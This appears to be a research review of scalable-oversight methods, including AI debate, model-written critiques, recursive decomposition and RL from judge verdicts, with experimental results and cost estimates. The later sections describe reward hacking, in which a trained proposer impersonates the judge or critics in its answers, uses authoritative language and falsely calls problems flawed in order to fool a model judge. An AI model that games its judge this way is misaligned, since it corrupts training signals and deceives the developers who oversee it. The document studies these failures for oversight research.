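Debate is a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Judges also did better after reading two separate arguments than after watching the models respond to each other.

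Accepting the stronger model's first answer would have been more accurate overall than disagreement resolution, without needing a discussion or a judge. Disagreement resolution was more accurate in only 5 of the 12 combinations, four of them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer. Judges were right about 38% of the time, although Claude alone had been right on 64% of the same questions. Accepting one model's answers requires knowing which model is stronger, but a modest sample of questions with known answers would be enough to detect a gap of 65% to 35%.

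The judges contributed almost nothing. When the two models agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the label was effectively the stronger models' answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason honestly. If these labels were used as rewards, a model could earn reward by persuading its partner, and the judge would be very unlikely to reject their answer.

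## Experiments with people helped by AI critiques or debates

An AI critique costs a few cents and a human grader's time costs dollars, so a critique can pay for itself by making the grader even slightly faster or more accurate. Most experiments on this have counted the flaws that people find in an output, but finding more flaws doesn't always lead to a more accurate verdict on the whole output.

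### More flaws in about the same time

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a short summary of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Some labellers worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could accept, edit or ignore each one. An early trial compared different amounts of help:

| Help | Minutes per summary | Flaws found | Minutes per flaw |
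|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

In the main experiment, labellers given critiques found about 50% more flaws, most of them minor. They spent about one more minute for each extra flaw they found. At $35 an hour, six and a quarter minutes of labelling costs $3.65, and eight critiques of a 3,000-token passage would add about five cents at the Sonnet prices used earlier.

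Some of the extra flaws might have been false ones that labellers accepted from the model. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a planted flaw and then judge whether the flaws other labellers reported were valid. Critiques raised the share of planted flaws that labellers found from 27% to 45%. The writers judged 73% of the reported flaws valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. Since labellers reported more flaws in total with critiques, the number of invalid flaws also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

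McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a GPT-4 critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings of critiques. They paid contractors to create programs with known bugs by inserting subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers, and to check that a critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They also used programs in which an earlier labeller had found a naturally occurring bug.

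Reviewers came from the pool of contractors who labelled ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. They took a median of around fifty minutes per review, which costs about $29 at $35 an hour. But CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human reviews being shorter, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular Python libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs.

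CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. When reviewers started from its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false or trivial complaints, though still more than people working alone. They often deleted comments but added them less often, so the developer is in effect paying them to filter a critique that is already good at finding bugs. CriticGPT generated 28 candidates for each critique. If the task and answer took 1,000 tokens and each candidate 300, all 28 would cost about 14 cents at Sonnet prices.

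*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques of short answers to questions about climate change. GPT-4 wrote the critiques and supported those about factual content with quotations from Wikipedia. The researchers wrote 30 flawed answers and gave each to three raters with critiques and three without.

| Raters who had to find the flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
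|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 83% | 93% |
| At least two of three | 60% | 77% |
| All three | 33% | 43% |

The difference in the middle row is only five flaws. Counting a flaw when any one rater reports it, instead of requiring two, helped more than the critiques did and cost nothing. But under that rule, a single mistaken rater could cause a good answer to be rejected.

Raters may also keep part of the benefit once the critiques are gone. In a separate comparison where raters worked without critiques, those who had used them on earlier answers found more problems than those who had never seen any.

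### From flaws to verdicts

These tests of flaw-finding used answers with known flaws, so a grader who rejected every answer would have scored well. Labels also have to be right about good answers. Saunders and colleagues gave labellers ordinary summaries written by a model. Critiques raised the share of summaries in which labellers reported a flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A developer who rejected every summary with a reported flaw would reject 24 more out of every 100 with critiques, but it is unknown whether those 24 deserved to be rejected.

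McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, they asked a person to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second labellers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The test also had no ground truth, so a false critique that persuaded the reviewer would count as a success.

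Saunders and colleagues ran the closest test of critiques as an aid to labelling. They asked labellers to choose the better of two summaries, the most common form of label in RLHF, and used the combined judgment of five unaided people as ground truth. Critiques written by people made a single labeller significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model made comparisons faster, but the gains in accuracy were small and within noise. Detecting an effect would have taken much more labelling, so they abandoned the test and counted flaws instead.

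The choice of ground truth may have hidden some of the benefit. If a critique exposed a flaw that most of the five unaided people had missed, a labeller who noticed it would have been marked wrong. The model was also far weaker than current critics, so the result doesn't rule out that current critics would improve labels.

Saunders and colleagues also compared critiques with direct grading, using a model for both. The task was to pick the honest summary from an honest and a misleading one. In direct grading, the model estimated the probability that each summary had a flaw. In the critique method, it wrote several critiques of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score as evidence of a flaw. Writing more critiques made this method more accurate, but never as accurate as direct grading. One likely reason is that the helpfulness score didn't measure how serious the flaw was, so a correct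 complaint about a trivial matter could count heavily.

An ideal experiment would train one model on labels from aided graders and another on labels from unaided graders, then compare the two models. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They also explain that this assumption could fail if a critic removes some human errors but adds consistent errors of its own, which can harm training.

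### Debates about disputed facts

Factual claims have known answers, so experimenters can check whether a judge's verdict is correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset whose compilers had checked them against journal articles. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each judge answered true or false, questioned two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The models had relevant sources and cited them. A session took about 11 minutes.

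| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After the session, debate judges were about ten points more accurate than consultancy judges (p < 0.01). The difference was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

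Consultancy failed because judges tended to follow the consultant even when the consultant was wrong. If we combine the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong.

The improvement of 6.9 points over the judges' first answers is more relevant to labels, but the judges gave those answers without the sources, which the debaters then quoted to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people grading directly would have done as well by spending the same 11 minutes with the sources. At $35 an hour, 11 minutes costs $6.42, so each error removed cost about $93 in judging time.

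A developer might want to use a judge's confidence as a graded reward. Rahman and colleagues measured the quality of that confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence ratings were much better after debates, but only slightly better than a constant 50%. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with model judges.

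### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological topics outside most people's knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater gave three speeches of at most 100 words, so a person could read a whole debate in under three minutes.

Each person in the main debate condition judged one debate. Of the 92 people, 38 (41.3%) answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

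The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing because, by design, about half the judges held a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The false statement in each debate fitted that belief, so these judges were likely to choose it.

With such judges, anything that weakens the belief raises accuracy, even if it teaches them nothing. If the debate had confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. The remaining rise to 57.6% could be chance, since 92 coin tosses would land at least that far from an even split about one time in six. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve in this way. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which is not statistically significant in a simple comparison of groups this size.

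The mix of beliefs among judges can determine whether debate appears to help. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from either a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% with the mistaken one. Average accuracy would fall from 52.3% to 50.8% in an even mix of such judges, but rise from 83.6% to 84.9% if only a tenth held the mistaken belief. These differences are small and may be noise, but they show why a result from an artificially balanced group doesn't predict the effect on ordinary graders. Rahman and colleagues also selected judges by belief, but their mainstream and sceptical judges started at similar accuracy, so selection distorted the baseline less.

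The balanced design does test whether debate can correct people who are systematically wrong, since repeated votes can't remove such errors. The human results are encouraging on this point, but the sample is small and no domain experts verified the statements.

A developer could also keep only the confident verdicts. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges' accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% among those at least 75% confident, and 75.0% among those at least 85% confident. The 85% threshold kept 27.6% of the verdicts, so each retained label would cost 3.6 times as much.

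### Several judges for one label

Carro and colleagues also combined the human judges' answers into group verdicts. The simple-majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for each gain).

Gains of more than 19 points make voting look much more effective than it was. Individual judges improved from about 47% to about 61%. Voting reinforces the more likely verdict, so it lowered the starting score and raised the final one. For a developer buying labels, the relevant comparison is between final scores, which were about 61% for one judge, 62.5% for a simple majority and 65.3% for a weighted vote.

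The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean about three people in each. Reading a 600-word debate takes about 2.7 minutes and costs $1.56 at $35 an hour. Two extra judges add $3.11 per label, so if weighted voting adds four points, each error removed costs about $78. This estimate is rough because the weighted vote and the simple majority differ by only two groups.

Discussion was a worse use of time. Groups of two to four people watched a debate, then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

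### Model judges on the same topics

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to models as well. The following judges had no instructions to hold a particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
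| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The small Gemma model lost the most accuracy and ended below chance, which can happen when a judge is too weak to assess the arguments. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little to gain. All five models were more accurate before a debate than the human judges were after one. On these claims, asking a model one direct question gives a more accurate label than having a person judge a debate, for a tiny fraction of the price. Human judgment would be worth paying for on questions where developers have reason to distrust the models' answers.

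Carro and colleagues also tested panels of model judges. They again gave the judges correct or mistaken beliefs, so that one group outnumbered the other by one judge. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any method of combining their answers.

Having the judges discuss a debate did not reliably improve their accuracy. Three rounds of discussion among seven judges add 21 calls to the seven needed for individual verdicts. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the change was not significant. With a mixture of models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the different models and how much from the personas.

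In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often changed their answer, whether or not they were right. Those who started with the correct belief did so 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who started with the mistaken one. Requiring a unanimous verdict made this worse and cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Having the judges vote separately avoids the pressure to agree and takes a third as many calls as the three rounds of discussion.

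### Graders who know what the model thinks

People who grade a model's output always know what it claimed, and Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects their judgment. They told participants that a model was usually but not always correct, then gave them a way to check its answers. The questions covered medicine, law and Lojban, a constructed language, and the model's answers were right 75% of the time.

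In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions and discussed them with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. Half the participants first read a model-written argument for each answer, much like a one-round debate. They reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant overall effect. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, where a grader might otherwise reward a false answer, but this finding was exploratory and needs a separate test.

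An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people answered factual questions correctly less often when the conversation went beyond one turn. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

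People had more time and better tools in the second study. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, paying $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of online research. All saw GPT-4's answer and explanation. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The list was similar to a critique, but it only showed people where to look, not what was wrong.

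| What people had | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10 | 73% |
| Web search and the model's answer | 53 per group on average | 74% |
| Web search, the model's answer and points to check | 53 per group on average | 73% |
| The model's answer accepted without checking | None | 75% |

The list didn't improve accuracy overall or on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so poor guidance may explain part of the failure.

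After their research, participants became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, where people earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. A long explanation contains many true statements, and a person who verifies a few of them may trust the conclusion too. In the clinic example, a grader could confirm the number of clinics, the dates and the arithmetic, and become more certain of a conclusion that depends on the deleted records.

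The ten people who used only web search varied widely in accuracy. Two answered 90% and 88% of the questions correctly, more than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answer, while two others answered only 50% and 58% correctly. If all ten had been equally able, chance would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the actual figure was 12. The choice of grader therefore mattered far more than the list of points to check.

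## Experiments with recursive decomposition

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, a model listed points to check and people did the checking. In recursive decomposition, models also do much of the checking.

### Amplification on puzzles with exact answers

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model X receives a permutation of 64 elements, a table that sends each element to a different place. The question is where an element ends up after up to 63 steps. For element x and 13 steps, training works as follows:

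1. The expert H asks X where x is after six steps, and X answers y.
2. H asks X where y is after six steps, and X answers z.
3. H looks up where the table sends z, which completes the 13 steps.
4. The result becomes the target, and X learns to predict it directly from the original question.

X starts by guessing, so most early targets are wrong. But H can answer questions about two or three steps by lookup alone, so X learns those first. Targets for four to seven steps then become mostly right, and X goes on to learn longer questions in the same way. Each target needs only one split because X has already learned to answer the shorter questions, whereas working out 63 steps from scratch would take 63 lookups.

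A second model learned to imitate H's splits from 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task. Direct supervision needed tens of millions of questions with correct answers, hundreds of times as many. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Each target took 3 to 10 calls to both models, but X trained on it about ten times. If X had used each target only once, the computation would have been about eleven times that of direct supervision. Rewards usually can't be reused this way, because each applies to a single new output.

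This success is weak evidence of how well people decompose tasks, because H was a hand-written program. Its splits were always valid, its lookups always returned correct answers, and on some tasks it could reject inconsistent answers. A person may forget a subquestion, word it ambiguously or combine the answers badly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

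### Summarizing books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize whole books, a task that few graders have time for. The books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13. It usually needed two more levels to reach a single summary.

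At every level, labellers chose the better of two summaries of the same text. Above the lowest level, that text consisted only of summaries from the level below, and labellers did not check it against the book, so mistakes could persist. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller one level up would treat the marriage proposal as true.

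Comparing two summaries of a passage took 1.8 minutes when labellers made three comparisons per reading, so each label cost about $1.05 at $35 an hour. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours, or more than $420, and writing a summary took another hour. Wu and colleagues estimated that labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the time needed for 100,000 labels on decomposed tasks.

That fifty-fold difference assumes one summary per reading. If someone read a book once and then compared 100 pairs of summaries at 1.5 minutes each, a whole-book label would take 8.7 minutes, about five times as long as a passage label. The labels would cover far fewer books, but each would compare final book summaries.

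To test the finished summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its summaries were on average significantly worse than human ones. Whole-book scores were also significantly lower than scores at any single level of the tree.

Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole-book labels, which they thought would probably be infeasible with simple methods. Their study therefore shows that decomposed labels can train a useful model, but not that they are as accurate as direct ones. Two results give some reason to doubt the labels from higher levels. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on the first group of passages and their combined summary, and labellers agreed less when the summaries they received were less coherent.

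### People who judge or answer one part

Ought (2020), a research organization, tested verdicts directly in an earlier experiment. Experts read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

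| What the judges saw | Judgments per claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 17 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 7 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step each | 32 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are inflated because Ought chose the passing threshold for each row after seeing the results. With other thresholds, accuracy in the bottom row was 55% to 67%. The data don't show whether subclaims improved accuracy over quotations alone.

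Direct grading would have taken far less time. Reading a 5,000-character review takes about four minutes, while 32 judgments take 16 minutes even at 30 seconds each, and the experts also had to build the argument. Ought withheld the review from its judges to imitate tasks too large for one person, so the experiment tests whether the method can work at all, not whether it is worth the extra time here.

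Under one threshold, judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that evidence for part of the claim was missing. The rebuttal writer could only quote the review, and it is hard to show that something is absent by quoting. The clinic report has the same kind of flaw, because its problem is the records that are no longer there.

In more recent experiments, models split the questions and people answer only the uncertain parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into an average of 8.9 subtasks and send 20% of the subtasks to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the QuALITY stories, although people received only 0.5% of the subtasks there. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points. The 122 test questions were spread over eight datasets, so each of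 these results depends on only a few questions.

The method didn't help at all with detecting deception. For questions about whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, the model created subtasks about the conversation's subject, such as gardening advice, and none about the deception itself.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 3,957 questions and three raters per question. Gemini split each question into parts and answered the parts it was confident about. The raters' majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it, compared with about 63.5% for Gemini alone.

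Despite this small gain, raters with help corrected fewer of Gemini's errors, which matters more for labels. On the questions Gemini got wrong, about 37 in every 100, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so they corrected about 8 errors per 100 questions with help and 13 without it. They also recognized fewer unsafe plans by AI agents, 84.9% instead of 89.7%. On one dataset, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

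### Models that do all the work

Ought later built decompositions that ran without people. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers ran a decomposition on research papers with known answers, traced each mistake to the step that caused it, and improved that step. The baseline picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it.

| Question about a paper | Answers tested | Baseline | Final version |
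|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing research | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Factors other than decomposition also contributed to these gains. For the language-processing questions, selecting better paragraphs raised accuracy to 55%, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 69%. A simple keyword search identified placebo trials with 94% accuracy but described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

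Much of the benefit also came from working around a small context window. The model could read and write only 4,096 tokens at once, less than a typical paper. Current models can read a whole paper at once, which makes direct grading a much stronger alternative.

Most of the human effort was needed only once. For the medical questions, two paid workers wrote each reference answer, and an Ought employee reviewed and often substantially corrected it. Developers then diagnosed errors, but Reppert and colleagues do not report how many hours this took. A developer who needs many labels of the same kind can spread this effort across them, but a new kind of task requires new reference answers and probably a new decomposition.

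The closest test of decomposition against direct grading kept both the judge and its material the same. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Each method used a single call. These are GPT-4.1's results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers:

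| What the judge split into claims | Accuracy | Incomplete answers recognized | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct grading) | 72.0% | 46.5% | 410 |
| The candidate answer | 56.5% | 16.0% | 475 |
| The reference answer | 93.3% | 87.0% | 526 |
| Both | 80.3% | 61.0% | 701 |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims made the labels less accurate, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Splitting the reference answer instead removed three quarters of the errors and used 28% more tokens. The methods ranked in the same order with two other models. When wrong answers contained misconceptions instead of omissions, splitting the candidate answer worked at least as well as direct grading.

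The gain is large partly because Zhang's incomplete answers contained only half of the reference's items, a gap that a judge checking the reference item by item would notice. Open-ended tasks also rarely come with a reference answer. For the clinic report, someone would first have to list what a sound analysis needs, including an account of missing records, because splitting the report into its own claims would miss the flaw.

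*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split claims for a larger judge. Using those splits, the judge reached an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 71.4%. That was the best result among the decomposers tested, but comparing decomposers doesn't show whether splitting claims beats grading them directly.

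### How errors accumulate

In the 53-call tree priced earlier, 27 leaves answer the smallest subquestions. If each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and the verdict needs them all, the chance that none is wrong is

0.98²⁷ = 0.58.

If the splits and combinations are also 98% reliable, the chance that all 53 steps are right is 34%. For all 27 leaves to be right 95% of the time, each would need to be about 99.8% reliable. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their puzzles, where accuracy fell slightly with each additional level.

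The effect on labels depends on how the tree combines its answers. If it rejects a clinic report whenever any leaf finds a problem, a sound report passes only 58% of the time because of false alarms. A report with a flaw that one leaf can detect passes only if that leaf misses it and no other leaf raises a false alarm, which happens 1.2% of the time. Ought's judges showed the same pattern, accepting few false claims but rejecting most true ones. But if no leaf checks for the flaw, the report passes 58% of the time, as often as a sound one.

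Repeated votes can reduce the false alarms. At the Sonnet prices used earlier, the tree costs $1.10 and each extra leaf call costs 2.5 cents.

| Rule | Sound reports accepted | Reports with one detectable flaw accepted | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any leaf finds a problem | 58% | 1.2% | None |
| Take a majority of three votes on every leaf | 97% | 0.1% | $1.35 |
| Add two votes only where a leaf finds a problem, then take the majority | 98% | 2.0% | $0.03–$0.08 |

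Rechecking only the reported problems is therefore by far the cheapest way to keep sound reports from being rejected, though it lets through slightly more flawed ones. Both voting rules help only if a leaf's errors are independent.

Redundant evidence also reduces errors. If three leaves test the same fact in different ways, their majority answer is wrong about 0.1% of the time instead of 2%. The placebo decomposition by Reppert and colleagues benefited from this redundancy, because several paragraphs of a paper often reveal whether there was a placebo.

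Another option is to turn the leaf verdicts into a graded score. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) does this when rewarding image generators, using a verifier that answers yes-or-no subquestions about each image. Training raised the verifier's agreement with human answers from 67% to 94%. Even at 94%, it would answer all of ten subquestions correctly only 54% of the time. In a simple average, one wrong answer would change the score by only a tenth, but a clinic report with nine sound parts and one fatal flaw would still score 0.9.

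Training the models inside the tree requires a signal for each node, which multiplies the labelling work. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reduces this work by training the model to write a rubric for each subtask and using the rubric's scores as rewards. An outside judge provides a separate signal that helps train only the rubric writing. Without that signal, the model could learn to inflate its scores without doing better work, a form of judge hacking.

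Errors that pass from one level to the next need a different check, because the combining step receives only the answers from the level below. Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers consult the original text when summaries are confusing or contradictory. In the clinic tree, letting all 13 combining calls reread the material would add $0.26. Human rereading would cost more. A 600-token passage takes about 2.5 minutes to read, so rereading all 10 to 13 passages behind one group of summaries would take a labeller 25 to 33 minutes and cost $15 to $19.

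## Training runs that use debate verdicts as rewards

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe labels for answers from models that had not trained against the judge. Elasky and colleagues, for example, measured how much critiques helped a judge grade answers, but did not train a model on the verdicts. Using verdicts as rewards makes the wrong answers that the judge accepts more common, so the judge has to grade a harder set of answers than the one on which the developer measured its accuracy.

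### How training changes what a label is worth

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answer school mathematics problems and grade its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

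| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

The share of correct verdicts fell from about 48% to about a quarter. The answers caused this drop, since a frozen copy of the original model, which Zhou kept as a judge, still went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 89%. When the reward came from the known answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge did not become more lenient.

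The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. In a test where the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. Judges are therefore easiest to exploit on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks where developers want better labels.

An inaccurate label can also train a model well. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average benefit of being correct is

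TPR − FPR

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and FPR is the false positive rate. In Zhou's experiment, this difference fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the model had almost nothing to gain from being right. The invented figures below show how differently two kinds of judge hacking affect it. They assume that 80% of answers are correct.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Label accuracy | MCC | Benefit of being correct |
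|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 45% | 87% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 95% | 90% | 78% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fooled by a harsh critic | 55% | 5% | 63% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The harsh critic lowers label accuracy more than the deceptive proposer does, but it preserves the reward for correct answers. A developer who compared only label accuracy would therefore choose the wrong training method.

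### Debate training on mathematics problems

In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic prevents the first kind of hacking. The proposer, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, a smaller, frozen model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

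They compared RLAIF, debate and RLVR. In RLAIF, the judge read only the solution before casting its eight votes on the final answer, and in debate it also read a short critique. A single model wrote the solutions and the critiques, and learned from both.

| Reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.63% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% |

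RLVR serves as an approximate ceiling, because its rewards use the true answers. Debate recovered this share of the gap between RLAIF and that ceiling:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The share is much less certain than the ranking. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were 73.69%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and 66% if RLVR's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its interval. These intervals are probably too narrow, because Kenton and colleagues counted several answers to the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes their statistics overconfident.

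A gain of two points is modest, but the runs differed more after their peaks. Under RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily and the proposer's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. Under debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Comparing only the peaks therefore makes RLAIF look better than it is. Finding the peak requires ground truth, and a developer who had ground truth for every task would use it as the reward. Without it, the developer could easily train past the peak and deploy a worse model.

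The RLAIF proposer learned crude tricks: it inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The debate proposer didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

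Such tricks may also spread easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, RLVR's rewards on new problems fell much further behind its training rewards, while the judge-based rewards fell behind only a little. They suggest that a model may be able to exploit the same judge error on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If a developer debates only 2% of outputs, the model could therefore still learn such a trick from the other 98%.

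Two cheaper changes to RLAIF did not help. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one sped up reward hacking, even when the total number of judgments was the same. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward.

In another test, the proposer was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction under both RLAIF and debate. Accuracy peaked at a similar level to training without the instruction, and debate kept its advantage. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that has learned to mislead may be harder to correct than one prompted to do so.

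These runs measured whether debate training improved a model's own answers. Arnesen and colleagues had earlier shown that self-play improved the judge's verdicts, but they could not test the model's own answers because their debaters argued for assigned ones.

### The overhead of a critic in training

RLAIF takes nine model calls per solution, one to write it and eight to vote on it. Debate takes ten because it adds a critique. Over a whole run, debate's overhead is proportionally larger because part of the training goes to the critic.

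Kenton and colleagues chose a turn at random, generated the debate up to that point once, and then sampled several versions of that turn. They trained the model only on those versions. If each sample contained eight versions, producing 16 training responses (in debate, eight for each role) would take the following work.

| | RLAIF | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that train the proposer | 16 | 8 |
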